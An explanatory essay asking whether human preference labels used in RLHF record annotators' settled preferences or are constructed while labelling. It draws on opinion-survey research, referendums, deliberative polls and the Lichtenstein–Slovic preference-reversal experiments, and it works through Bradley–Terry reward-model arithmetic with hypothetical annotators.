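# Does Human Feedback Reveal Preferences or Help to Create Them?

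## What a preference label is assumed to record

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, chiefly large language models, on people's judgments of which response is better. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down a rule for, such as how clear an explanation is or whether a reply to a worried person is kind enough. Annotators, who are usually paid, judge the responses, and developers store each judgment as a preference label, which records either that one response is better than another or a score for a single response. The method became famous with ChatGPT. It is now one part of a longer training process, and AI systems give some of the labels that people used to give, but Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

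Developers usually assume that a preference label records, perhaps with some error, a preference the annotator already had. Psychologists and survey researchers have long had grounds to doubt this kind of assumption. People answer questions on which they have no opinion, and they often work out what they prefer while answering. Their answers can then depend heavily on how the question is asked, including its wording, layout, order and instructions. If annotators do the same, a model trained on their labels learns quirks of how the questions were asked along with whatever the annotators value.

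### From one click to a trained model

Lambert describes RLHF in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they use the reward model to score new responses from the language model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

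In one comparison, adapted from an example in the textbook, a user writes that they have a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. Response A calls the feeling normal and suggests one practice run followed by rest. Response B tells the user to practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The annotator reads both and marks a point on a scale. In its early RLHF work, Anthropic used an eight-point scale, from A far better to B far better. It had no midpoint, so an annotator who thought the responses equally good still had to favour one. Other interfaces allow a tie.

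Suppose she marks the mildest preference for A. Most developers now discard the strength of her preference and record only that she chose A over B. Meta's team used the strength when it trained Llama 2, by adding a margin to the training formula, but dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. The standard formula also leaves out her hesitation, the side of the screen on which A appeared, and the comparisons she had just made.

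The reward model then has to turn many such records into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts the difference between two scores into the probability that one response wins. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of the two responses:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance of choosing A. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same number to both changes nothing. Solving for that difference gives r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the rate at which annotators choose A. If they choose A 75% of the time, the difference is ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. A 90% rate corresponds to a difference of about 2.20.

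Training reaches these values by small corrections. Each label for A widens the gap by a step proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability that the current scores imply for A, and each label for B narrows it by a step proportional to P. With 75 labels for A and 25 for B, the steps cancel when 75 × (1 − P) = 25 × P, at P = 0.75 and a gap of 1.10. In practice, developers rarely collect a hundred labels on one pair. The reward model scores new text using features which that text shares with labelled text, so the gap in this example is better understood as the difference in score between warm and blunt replies, learned over many prompts.

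In the last step, the language model comes to produce more warm replies because they score higher. The annotator's judgment affects the finished system only through that score. Lambert calls the score a proxy objective at best, and developers limit how much the language model may change to raise it.

Nothing so far requires the annotator to have preferred A before she saw the screen, since fitting the formula takes only the frequencies of choices. The assumption that she did comes from the standard interpretation, in which each item has a hidden strength and people's choices are a noisy reflection of it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that RLHF practitioners assume that the person has a preference over the response, that the task captures it, and that combining people who disagree recovers the true signal. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks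 of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the premise much further back, to the philosophical assumptions that human preferences exist and that all of them can be measured. They add a presumption specific to current practice, that the reward model remains a suitable target even if preferences change with time and context.

### Three claims about the same label

It helps to separate three claims that people often run together.

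The *reporting claim* is that the annotator reports a settled preference, one that she held before she was asked and gives consistently across times and wordings. A settled preference can be weak, in which case she will sometimes answer the same close comparison differently, but she should favour one option over the other at a steady rate.

The *construction claim* is that the annotator forms her preference during elicitation, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. This constructed preference can be sincere, and she may give good reasons for it.

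The *after-effect claim* is that giving the label causes the person to prefer something afterwards that she would not otherwise have preferred. A change that remains after she has given the judgment is a lasting preference change.

| Claim | Same question again | Same question, reworded or laid out differently | Later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Same answer, or the same rate if the leaning is weak | No change beyond chance | Choices outside the task agree with the label |
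| Construction | Answers hold while the same considerations come to mind, and move when others do | Answers shift with wording, order or response scale | The label predicts choices only where the later situation raises similar considerations |
| After-effect | Answers differ from those of comparable people who never gave the label | The difference survives the rewording | People who gave the label choose differently from comparable people who did not |

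Reporting and construction are rival accounts of where a label came from. The after-effect claim is about whether giving the label changes the person's preference. It is compatible with either account, since even a person who reports a settled preference may hold it more firmly afterward.

Repeated questions alone are therefore weak evidence for the reporting claim. If an annotator picks A on Monday and again on Friday, she may have a settled preference. But she may also have built the same preference twice because the same screen prompted the same thoughts, or built it on Monday and kept it. In the last case, construction and an after-effect together produce the consistency that the reporting claim predicts. Rewording the question on Friday tests whether the identical screen produced the matching answers. Detecting an after-effect requires a measurement from before Monday, and preferably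 a comparison group that first sees the question on Friday.

The construction claim can be true when the after-effect claim is false. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (2008), Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues asked 28 students to rate, from −5 to +5, how desirable various features of a job would be, such as a cubicle or a short commute. The students then chose between two imaginary job offers, each better on two features and worse on two, and rated the features again. Their ratings shifted in favour of the job they chose. A week later, the ratings no longer differed significantly from the initial ones, and in a second experiment, with 82 students, the shift was gone within 15 minutes. Earlier studies by the same group found that most of this kind of shift happens before people announce a decision, so it seems to be part of deciding rather than a justification added later.

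The experiment was small, the jobs were imaginary, and there was no comparison group of students who made no choice. One measure also barely recovered. Students had lowered their ratings of how important the features were on which their chosen job was worse. These ratings fell from 5.7 to 4.57 on a scale of 0 to 8, and a week later the figure was only 4.75. The experiment is enough to show that making a choice can construct a preference without a lasting after-effect, but hardly enough to show that this usually happens.

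Writing on RLHF sometimes blurs the distinction. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert tells students that preferences drift during and after labelling. Drift during labelling could be construction, and drift afterwards could be an after-effect, though people's tastes also change for reasons unrelated to annotation. Lambert and colleagues were more careful in 2023 about whether labelling itself causes the change. They listed the effect of repetitive labelling on a person's preferences as an open question, and the 2026 textbook still lists it as one.

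### Three annotators with the same score

Three hypothetical annotators, Ana, Ben and Carla, each compare a hundred pairs of replies to anxious users. In every pair, model A's reply is warm and model B's is blunt. Model A's reply always appears first on the screen. Each annotator chooses model A's reply 75 times.

Ana slightly prefers warmth, and did before she took the job. On close pairs, her judgments vary around that preference. The standard interpretation of Bradley–Terry describes an annotator like her.

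Ben labels five pairs of replies a day for 20 days, and he means each answer when he gives it. On 15 days he thinks first of how the user feels and always picks A, the warm reply, for a total of 75 labels. On the other five days he thinks of how little time the user has and always picks the blunt reply.

Carla has no view about warmth or bluntness. On half the pairs she picks whichever reply comes first, which gives 50 labels for A. On the rest she picks at random, which gives about 25 more for A.

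For each of the three annotators, a developer counts 75 labels out of 100 and fits a score gap of 1.10. Repeating the same hundred comparisons on other days would do little to tell the annotators apart. If their wobbles, moods and random clicks are independent from one round to the next, each annotator repeats an earlier answer with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, so Ana, who has a genuine preference, looks exactly as unreliable as Carla, who has none.

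Suppose the developer now randomises the order, so that each model's reply comes first half the time. Ana and Ben stay at about 75 if order doesn't influence them. Carla's habit of taking the first reply now gives A 25 labels instead of 50, her random clicks still give it 25, and her total falls to about 50. With a hundred comparisons, chance alone typically moves such a total by about five, so a drop of 25 is easy to detect. The pooled rate for the three annotators falls from 225 in 300 to 200 in 300, and the fitted gap from 1.10 to about 0.69. Carla's labels still contain no information about warmth. Randomising only stops them from favouring model A, and they now add noise that pulls the gap towards zero.

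If the developer had left the order fixed, her habit would have shown up in the scores as a preference for warm writing. The reward model receives the text of the two replies but not their position, so her extra labels for A would have raised the scores for whatever distinguishes A's text.

Carla's answers are non-attitudes, meaning answers from a person who has no opinion. The apparent 75% preference for A is a measurement artefact, a pattern that comes from the instrument or the task, for example from display order, rather than from the person's view. Either can occur without the other. A person with no opinion who clicks at random gives non-attitudes but leaves no pattern. Someone with firm opinions may still favour the first reply when two are close, so their answers contain an artefact as well as a real preference.

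Randomising the order doesn't distinguish Ana from Ben. Sorting the labels by date would, but only because Ben's labels in this example agree within each day and change overnight. If his attention shifted from one pair to the next, the dates wouldn't help either. A better test is to change the wording but keep the meaning, for instance by asking which reply "is more helpful" on some pairs and which "would help this user more" on others. Ana's rate should stay the same, while Ben's may rise if mentioning the user makes him think more about feelings. The test works only if the new wording doesn't change the question. Even a person with settled preferences could answer differently if told that the user has two minutes to spare.

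It is debatable whether Ben's labels are a problem. Ghafouri and colleagues also describe an annotator who chooses A in 75% of contexts. They grant that training on this rate can be defensible when the choices vary because the annotator is weighing legitimate considerations. But they object that standard models of noisy choice do not distinguish this annotator from one who has no preference, or from one who responds to surface wording and order. How much weight Ben's answers deserve depends on what developers want labels for, which is also disputed.

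### Made or found

The claim that preferences are constructed comes from psychology and predates RLHF. Slovic's 1995 review article, *The Construction of Preference*, opens with a story about three baseball umpires, taken from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them." Applied to preferences, the first umpire is a person who reads an inner value as one reads a thermometer, with possible error. The second knows the value outright, like the multiplication table, and the third creates it while answering. Slovic sides with the third. The Bradley–Terry interpretation matches the first, since it treats a label as a possibly mistaken reading of an existing value.

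Slovic's argument relies on two conditions that any theory of rational choice needs. A person's ordering of the options must not depend on how someone describes them (description invariance) or on whether the person is asked to choose between them, rate them or price them (procedure invariance). If either condition fails, the person's answers do not come from a single scale of value. There would then be a separate gap between A and B for each way of asking, and the developer would have fitted the reward model to the gap for the method used on the labelling screen.

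John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson developed the same idea in the early 1990s, arguing that people assemble a preference on the spot from whichever considerations seem relevant. Simon and colleagues repeat a comparison from this literature, that forming a preference is more like architecture than archaeology. The considerations themselves may well predate the preference. Ben cares about comfort and time throughout the month, but he has no fixed rate of exchange between them.

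Economists have a rival account, in which people discover stable preferences through experience. Charles Plott named it the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). On this view, an inexperienced person's answers can be erratic and easily swayed even though the person has a stable preference. Plott argues that economists study individuals mainly to understand markets, committees and other groups, so the choices people settle into matter more than their first attempts. Slovic himself reports a result that favours this account. After many failed attempts, economists eliminated one well-known inconsistency between people's choices and the prices they put on the options, using markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

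Both accounts predict that beginners will give unstable answers, so finding that new annotators contradict themselves doesn't show which account is right. The accounts differ on the effect of practice. If people discover their preferences, those who start with different wordings or different early examples should converge on the same answers as they practice. If people construct them, practice may well make each person consistent, but people who started differently could still settle on different answers. An annotator whose answers change over her first thousand labels might be finding out what she likes or acquiring a taste from the work, and we can't tell which from her labels alone. Annotation also meets only some of the conditions in Plott's account. It offers plenty of repetition, but an annotator comparing replies to a panicking speaker never has to give a presentation using the reply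 she chose.

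## Opinion surveys, referendums and deliberation

Political scientists ran into the same difficulty with voters long before anyone paid people to compare AI responses. In 1956 the Survey Research Center at the University of Michigan asked a national sample of Americans about government policy, then asked the same people the same questions in 1958 and 1960. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Converse used these interviews to show that many people who took a side did not take the same side two years later. Political scientists have argued ever since over whether such people had no opinion, several competing ones, or one that the questions measured badly.

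### The same question two years later

A typical question asked people whether they agreed with a statement, such as that the government should leave electric power and housing to private businessmen. On questions like this, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 that coin flips would have produced. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review prepared for the US National Academy of Sciences, gives correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 between answers two years apart, where 0 means that the first answer does not help predict the second and 1 means that it predicts it perfectly. Party loyalty was much steadier than any policy opinion. Opinions on school desegregation, and on fair treatment for black Americans in jobs and housing, were among the steadier policy opinions. Opinions on foreign aid were less steady, and those on leaving power and housing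 to private business were the least steady.

In 1956 and 1960 the interviewers told people that they didn't expect everyone to have an opinion about everything, and they asked whether each person had one before asking what it was. So the unstable answers came from people who had just said they had an opinion.

Ordinary changes of mind don't explain the pattern well. The totals barely moved, so changes in one direction would have had to cancel out changes in the other almost exactly. And a person's 1956 answer predicted her 1960 answer just as well as her 1958 answer did. If opinions had been drifting, the 1958 answer should have been the better predictor.

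Converse proposed that on each question the public splits into people who hold a firm opinion and never change it, and people who answer at random every time. He called this the black and white model. If the model is right, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was answering at random, so the switchers' 1958 answers should not predict their 1960 answers. Those who kept the same side include both people with firm opinions and people who repeated themselves by chance, so their 1958 and 1960 answers should be partly correlated. For the question about power and housing, the model predicted correlations of 0 for the switchers and 0.47 for the rest, and Converse found 0.004 and 0.49. He estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on that question. The model fitted the other questions less closely, which he attributed to a small number of people who really had changed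 their minds.

The fit is impressive, but it is better evidence against gradual change than for two separate groups. A public in which 30% hold firm and 70% answer at random produces the same figures as one in which nobody has a firm opinion and nobody answers at random. In the second public, half the people lean towards yes and half towards no, and each person gives the answer she leans towards about 77% of the time. The chance that she gives the same answer twice is 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%, which is Converse's 13 in 20. A switcher is as likely to have gone from yes to no as from no to yes, whichever way she leans, because both sequences have probability 0.77 × 0.23. Her second answer therefore doesn't help predict her leaning or her third answer, and the correlation among switchers is again 0. Among people who give the same answer twice, it is about 0.46.

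Converse saw part of this problem. He is right, in a note, that people with leanings between 60% and 90% are not needed to explain the answers about power and housing, but the answers don't rule such people out. We cannot tell from three interviews whether the public is a mixture of firm believers and people like Carla, who has no view, or is made up of people like Ana, who has a mild one.

He also picked out people who had brought up a subject, such as race, without prompting in the open-ended parts of the interviews. Their answers to the standard questions on that subject were much steadier than other people's, and began to approach the steadiness of party loyalty. Everyone was asked the same questions, so bad wording alone can't explain why other people's answers changed so much.

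The interviews Converse analyzed were about two years apart, and by his account only some people answered at random. Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply this research to RLHF, slightly overstate his findings when they write that the same person, asked months apart, gave essentially random answers.

### Opinions about a law that does not exist

Converse's panel could not show for certain whether a given person had an opinion. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati avoided this problem by asking people in the Cincinnati area whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975 should be repealed. The Act did not exist, so nobody could have had an opinion on it, but according to Smith, 33% took a side.

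People could say they didn't know, but the interviewers didn't offer that answer. When interviewers did offer it, far fewer people took a side. *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) describes the share taking a side falling from about a third to about one in ten, both in Bishop's work and in similar experiments by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser on laws that almost nobody had heard of. HuffPost describes another of Bishop's experiments, in which offering the answer "haven't thought much about this issue" cut the share from 24% to 4%.

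Later surveys mostly found lower figures than Bishop's original third, probably because they made it easier not to take a side. HuffPost and the polling company YouGov repeated the question online during Obama's presidency, with "unsure" among the listed answers, and 15% of 334 people took a side. Jones's *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* reported that YouGov found 18% took a side in Britain, evenly split between repealing the Act and keeping it. Sturgis and Smith asked British people in 2006 about an invented Monetary Control Bill and an invented Agricultural Trade Bill. Only 15% supported or opposed the first and 11% the second, but a further fifth to a quarter picked "neither support nor oppose".

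Most of these answers don't look random. In Smith's review, people seem to have supported the American Monetary Control Act, a real but obscure law on banking regulation, because they favoured programmes to curb inflation and took the Act to be one. Party loyalty can also shape answers. When HuffPost told people that President Obama wanted the Public Affairs Act repealed, 39% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats disagreed. When it told them that Republicans in Congress wanted the repeal, 28% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans disagreed. Sturgis and Smith found that people who described themselves as interested in politics were more likely to take a side on an invented bill, and on the agricultural bill the effect was larger when the interviewer had asked about their interest first.

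The usual tests for a non-attitude can miss opinions like those on the Public Affairs Act. Ghafouri and colleagues write that non-attitudes show no consistency over time and do not correlate with related attitudes. But a woman who opposes whatever Obama proposes will oppose his proposed repeal of the Act this month and next month, and her answer will fit her answers on other subjects. She has no settled view of the Act, so she constructs a preference about it from her settled view of Obama.

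People also give opinions on real issues they know little about. Smith cites a Gallup survey in which 96% of Americans had an opinion on the importance of a balanced federal budget, but only 3% knew that the budget was in deficit and roughly by how much. He warns against concluding that everyone else's opinion was meaningless. For example, a free-market conservative can oppose raising the minimum wage without knowing its current level, because he opposes minimum wages in principle.

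A "don't know" can be just as hard to interpret. Smith compared the kinds of non-answer people gave in the 1956 election survey. About 60% were statements of no opinion, but 34% were answers such as "not sure, it depends", which suggest that the person saw reasons on both sides. An annotator who marks two AI responses as tied may likewise have no view, or may see equally good reasons for choosing either.

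### Answers as draws from competing considerations

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argue that people have conflicting considerations on most issues. A question about public housing might remind someone of a cousin who needs a flat, or of a news story about waste. They argue that people answer from whatever comes to mind at that moment, rather than reviewing everything they think about the subject, and that recent thoughts are more likely to come to mind.

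In the simplest version, a person answers from a single consideration. If 60% of a woman's considerations favour a policy, she says yes with probability 0.6, so the chance that she gives the same answer twice is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. A man with no view who flips a coin gives the same answer twice 50% of the time. Telling this difference from chance would take roughly 2,500 repeated questions. How often each says yes is more informative, since in a hundred independent answers she would say yes about 60 times and he about 50.

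People give steadier answers when they consult more considerations. If she draws nine considerations and goes with the majority, she says yes 73% of the time and gives the same answer twice 61% of the time. With 25 draws, the figures are 85% and 74%. Her values are the same in both cases, but she consults more considerations in the second.

Zaller and Feldman also had some evidence of what people were thinking about when they answered. In a 1987 pilot survey, interviewers asked half the respondents to talk about an issue before answering, and the other half to say, just after answering, what had gone through their minds. People who mentioned considerations on both sides gave less stable answers when interviewed again later. People's accounts of their own thinking are not a reliable record of how they decided, but the link with later instability is hard to explain if the thoughts they reported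 were irrelevant.

Ben fits this theory well. On some days he thinks of the user's feelings, and on others of the user's lack of time. His mix of considerations is stable, and any single answer is only a sample from it. To learn the mix, a developer would need questions that drew fairly on all of it. If the screen always prompted the same consideration, Ben's answers would be very steady but would give a poor estimate of how he weighs feelings against time.

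### Noisy questions about steady opinions

Christopher Achen analyzed the same interviews as Converse and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), he treats each answer as a real opinion plus an error, which might come from vague wording or from a response scale that doesn't include the person's view. If the errors in different years are unrelated, they weaken the correlation between two interviews equally, whether they are two or four years apart. Real changes of mind would usually weaken the four-year correlation more. So if both correlations are 0.35, error accounts for the whole gap between 0.35 and 1, and the real opinions have not changed. Converse had taken similar correlations over two and four years as a sign of random answering.

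Smith reports that Achen concluded the fault lay mainly with the questions rather than the people answering them. Informed and interested respondents had nearly as much trouble as everyone else, which is hard to reconcile with Converse's finding that the most engaged respondents gave much steadier answers. Smith doubts that anyone can fully separate the two kinds of error. If a vague question confuses people who have thought little about a subject but not those who have thought about it a lot, the error comes from both the question and the person.

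Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder revived the measurement-error view in *The Strength of Issues* (2008). They averaged each person's answers to many questions on one broad subject, such as moral issues or the government's role in the economy. These averages were much more stable over time than answers to single questions. Averaging more questions made them more stable, and their stability could approach that of party loyalty.

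A simple model shows why. Suppose that 30% of the variation in answers to each question reflects an unchanging general leaning that all the questions share, and that the rest is independent error. For k questions, the correlation between people's averages in two different years is then

0.3k / (1 + 0.3(k − 1))

This gives 0.30 for one question, 0.68 for five, 0.81 for ten and 0.90 for twenty.

Averaging therefore recovers broad leanings very well, and the 2008 results are good evidence that many people have lasting ones. But the results don't show that people had an opinion on each question before hearing it. Someone who makes up each answer on the spot, from considerations that mostly favour government action, will also have a fairly stable average over 20 questions. Averaging also discards views that are specific to one question. A woman who generally favours public services may oppose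 public housing because she grew up in it, and averaging treats her firm objection as error. Yet averaging doesn't remove errors that all the questions share. Carla's habit of picking the first reply would give her a steady average as long as model A's reply came first.

Averaging helps little with a single question on a new issue. Researchers first have to decide which older questions are about the same thing, and people may disagree about that. Even a well-measured general leaning may not show what a person thinks about the new issue. Someone's views on markets and on medicine may both be stable, yet support opposite answers on whether hospitals should pay kidney donors.

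### Votes on treaties and constitutions

Voters in a referendum answer only one question, so their answers can't be averaged across several, and few of them have read the text when the vote is on ratifying a treaty or constitution. Lawrence LeDuc, in *Opinion Change and Voting Behaviour in Referendums* (2002), distinguishes campaigns that form opinions from campaigns that reverse them. Opinions form during a campaign when the issue is new to most voters, who make up their minds as parties and the media argue about it. Opinions reverse when voters already have a view on a more familiar issue and the campaign takes the debate in a new direction.

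Poll totals alone can't show whether a campaign changed voters' opinions or gave them their first real ones. In August 1992 Canada's political leaders agreed on the Charlottetown Accord, a long package of constitutional amendments. Early polls showed it ahead, and in October voters rejected it by about 54% to 46%. If the early supporters had weighed the Accord, the campaign changed their minds. But they may only have liked the sound of an agreement that would end a long constitutional quarrel. In that case they were closer to the people who took a side on the Public Affairs Act, and the campaign gave them their first real opinion of the Accord.

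Overall results can also exaggerate how many people changed their minds. In June 2001, 54% of Irish voters rejected the Treaty of Nice, and in October 2002, 63% approved it. Yet about 530,000 people voted No in each referendum, while the Yes vote doubled as turnout rose. Much of the swing may have come from people who hadn't voted the first time. Only interviews with the same people before and after, as in Converse's panel, can show how many switched.

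People can approve a text that somebody else wrote without having wanted it beforehand. They can even approve the opposite of what they have just said. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed two of each person's survey answers, and 69% of people accepted at least one reversal.

### Opinions after deliberation

Organisers of deliberative polls give people time to consider an issue before recording their opinions. They interview a random sample of the public, then invite its members to spend a weekend discussing the issue in small groups, with balanced briefing material and experts to question. Afterwards they ask the original questions again. Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Roger Jowell's *Considered Opinions* (2002) describes the first national deliberative poll, for which about 300 people met in Manchester in 1994 to discuss crime. The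 share who agreed that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way of fighting crime fell from 57% before the weekend to 38% after it.

Organisers need a control group that answers both surveys without attending, because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that opinions were moving anyway, or that people answer differently the second time they hear a question. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues had a control group for America in One Room, a weekend in Texas in 2019 where more than 500 registered voters discussed five issues, including immigration and health care. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021) reports that Republicans and Democrats moved a long way towards each other relative to that group. Among Republicans, for instance, support for making undocumented immigrants leave the country before applying to live there legally fell from about four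 in five to about two in five. The control group makes it unlikely that outside events caused the change, but it can't show how much was due to the particular briefing or to the other participants.

Whether a person's later view reveals what they already wanted or replaces it depends partly on what changed. A man who always wanted less crime changes his mind about prison when he learns that it reduces crime less than he thought. His aim is the same, and his second answer expresses it better than his first did. But a woman who comes to care more about immigrants after spending the weekend with some has acquired a concern that no interviewer could have found beforehand. Both appear in the results as a change in support for a policy.

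*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) provides some evidence about which opinions discussion changes. At a deliberative poll in the New Haven area of Connecticut, half the participants discussed expanding the local airport and then sharing tax revenue between towns. The other half discussed the topics in reverse order, so the organisers could compare people who had discussed a topic with people who hadn't yet reached it. Discussion had only a slight effect on opinions about the airport, which was already a prominent local issue. It had a much larger effect on opinions about revenue sharing, which was not prominent. Two topics provide only thin evidence, but the results are what one would expect if discussion mostly gives people opinions they lacked and overturns few that they held.

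Deliberative polling leaves open whether people discover or construct the views they end up with. On Plott's account, groups that begin with different information should converge once they have enough experience. Organisers of deliberative polls usually give everyone the same briefing, so if people agree more at the end, the reason may be the briefing rather than values they already held. Evidence that the new views last wouldn't settle the question either. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin and colleagues report that people who attended America in One Room still differed from the control group a year later, both in how they intended to vote and in how they voted. They may have been voting on values that the weekend helped them recognise, or on values that they acquired there.

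### Which AI comparisons resemble survey questions

Hardly any of this matters when one response gives Australia's capital as Sydney and the other gives it as Canberra. An annotator who knows the answer will choose Canberra in any month and under almost any wording. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many RLHF tasks involve such a clear difference in quality, and that comparing two concrete texts is sometimes more direct than answering an abstract question. They think RLHF resembles opinion surveys when annotators judge such things as political neutrality, harmfulness, emotional support and controversial advice, particularly in unfamiliar cases. Suppose a user asks whether to report his brother to the police, and one response urges him to do it while the other suggests talking to his brother first. Most annotators will have considerations on both sides and no settled view of how to weigh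 them. If Zaller and Feldman are right, the label depends on which considerations the annotator happens to think of.

A comparison can be hard even when it has a right answer, because the annotator may not be able to recognise it. If two responses disagree about the tax treatment of a home office and she knows nothing about tax, she is in much the same position as a person asked about the Monetary Control Act. She will look for clues, such as which response sounds more confident or gives more detail, and answer sensibly on that basis. Her labels may be quite consistent, and a reward model may learn from them that people want confidence and detail. Like the conservative who doesn't know the minimum wage, she could still have some well-founded preferences, such as for a response that tells the user to check with an accountant.

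Annotators must also rate content about which they have no preference, such as the generic greetings and routine factual responses that Ghafouri and colleagues mention.

Converse's results also suggest that people are consistent on particular subjects more than in general. Different controversies had engaged different people, so one man might have firm opinions about race but none about foreign aid, and his neighbour the reverse. There were exceptions, since more than five times as many people had stable opinions on all eight issues as chance would have produced. But a former nurse might judge replies to frightened patients very consistently and have no view on whether a summary of a trade dispute is fair. A developer who dropped her for contradicting herself about trade would also lose her judgments about patients.

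## Experiments that change the form of the question

Converse's interviewers asked the same questions each time, but psychologists have also changed the form of the question. They did this to test procedure invariance, Slovic's condition that a person should put options in the same order whether choosing between them, rating them or pricing them. Slovic helped find the best-known violation of this condition in 1971, before his 1995 review.

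### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Suppose a woman can play one of two gambles. The safe gamble offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their expected values, meaning the average results over many plays, are almost equal:

Safe gamble: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

Long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

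A participant chooses a safe gamble over a long shot. Later she imagines owning a ticket for each gamble and names the lowest price at which she would sell it. She asks $3.90 for the safe gamble and $7.50 for the long shot. Going by her prices, the long shot is worth nearly twice as much to her as the gamble she chose.

The pair comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). The woman is invented, but her prices are typical. In the paper's first experiment, students' asking prices averaged 7 cents below the expected value for safe gambles and $3.56 above it for long shots.

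The 173 students, all male undergraduates, chose between the gambles in each pair, did other work for about an hour, and then priced the gambles one at a time. Nobody played for money. Of the 173, 127 priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe gamble. Only 29 ever made the opposite reversal, choosing a long shot and pricing the safe gamble higher. Students felt about as strongly about the safe choices that their prices later contradicted as about those that their prices supported, so the reversals didn't come from indifference. The average ratings were 3.10 and 3.06, on a scale from 1 for a slight preference to 4 for a very strong one.

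Random mistakes don't explain the results either. Suppose each person truly prefers one gamble in a pair, but sometimes errs when choosing and sometimes when pricing. Let p be the probability that the true preference is for the safe gamble. Let a be the share of answers that favour the safe gamble both times, and d the share that favour the long shot both times. Let b be the share in which people choose the safe gamble but price the long shot higher, and c the share with the opposite reversal. If errors are equally likely whichever gamble a person prefers, the error rates cancel out and leave

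p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

In the first experiment, a was 8.5%, b was 42.5%, c was 3.1% and d was 45.9%, so the right-hand side is about 0.29. But p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25, its value when p is one half. If p is one half, the two kinds of reversal should also be equally common, but one was nearly 14 times as common as the other. The calculation rules out only mistakes that are equally likely whichever bet a person prefers. If pricing pushes people towards long shots, their answers can still reflect a true preference, but with a consistent distortion.

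Lichtenstein and Slovic thought pricing did push people in this way. A price is an amount of money, so people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. They need to take hardly anything off the $4 prize in the safe gamble but a lot off the $16 prize in the long shot. When people choose, they can compare the gambles directly and have no such starting point.

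A second experiment, with 49 new pairs, supports this explanation. Students chose the safe gamble 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger loss, but only 34% when it carried the smaller one. The size of the loss made no such difference to their prices. A bigger prize made them more likely to price the long shot higher, but was almost uncorrelated with their choices. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, also concluded that the main cause is a failure of procedure invariance, especially the overpricing of long shots. They found that theories in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A could not adequately explain the reversals.

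### Real money and careful answers

An economist might object that people don't think hard about imaginary gambles. In their third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic gave 14 students long individual instructions and let them play the gambles for real winnings. Each student made every choice and named every price three times. Before the last round, the experimenter reminded him of his earlier answers and urged him to reconsider.

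The experimenters also gave students a financial reason to state their true prices. After a student named his price for a gamble, a roulette wheel set a counteroffer. If the counteroffer matched or beat his price, he sold the gamble at the counteroffer price. Otherwise he played it. A student who asks $6 for a gamble worth $4 to him will miss a sale at $5, so he does best by naming his true value. Even so, students chose the safe gamble but priced the long shot higher in 32% of pairs, and made the opposite reversal in about 5%.

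Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with a student who had chosen a 35 in 36 chance of 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of 1,600 points all three times he was asked. He had also priced each gamble three times, putting the safer one at 400 points each time and the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550. Lichtenstein showed him how he would lose points by acting on these answers. He would buy the riskier gamble from her for 550 points, trade it for the safer one, which he preferred, and sell that back to her for 401. He would then own neither gamble and have 149 fewer points, and she could repeat the same trades.

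The student saw the problem and laughed at himself, but he had trouble fixing it. He thought that pricing the long shot below 400 would misstate what it was worth to him, and that he would not be happier playing it. Anyone who asked him only to choose, or only to name prices, would have concluded that he had a settled preference. Of the 11 students interviewed, nine eventually changed at least one answer, three of them only after hearing how they could lose points in this way. The other two refused to change anything.

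The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to make the effect go away, but it persisted. *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (Grether and Plott, 1979) describes their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics." Without real payments, people who chose the safe gamble priced the long shot higher 56% of the time. With real payments, they did so 70% of the time. But people who played for money also chose the safe gamble less often, so these reversals made up about a quarter of all pairs in both groups. The rise from 56% to 70% therefore doesn't show that money made people less consistent.

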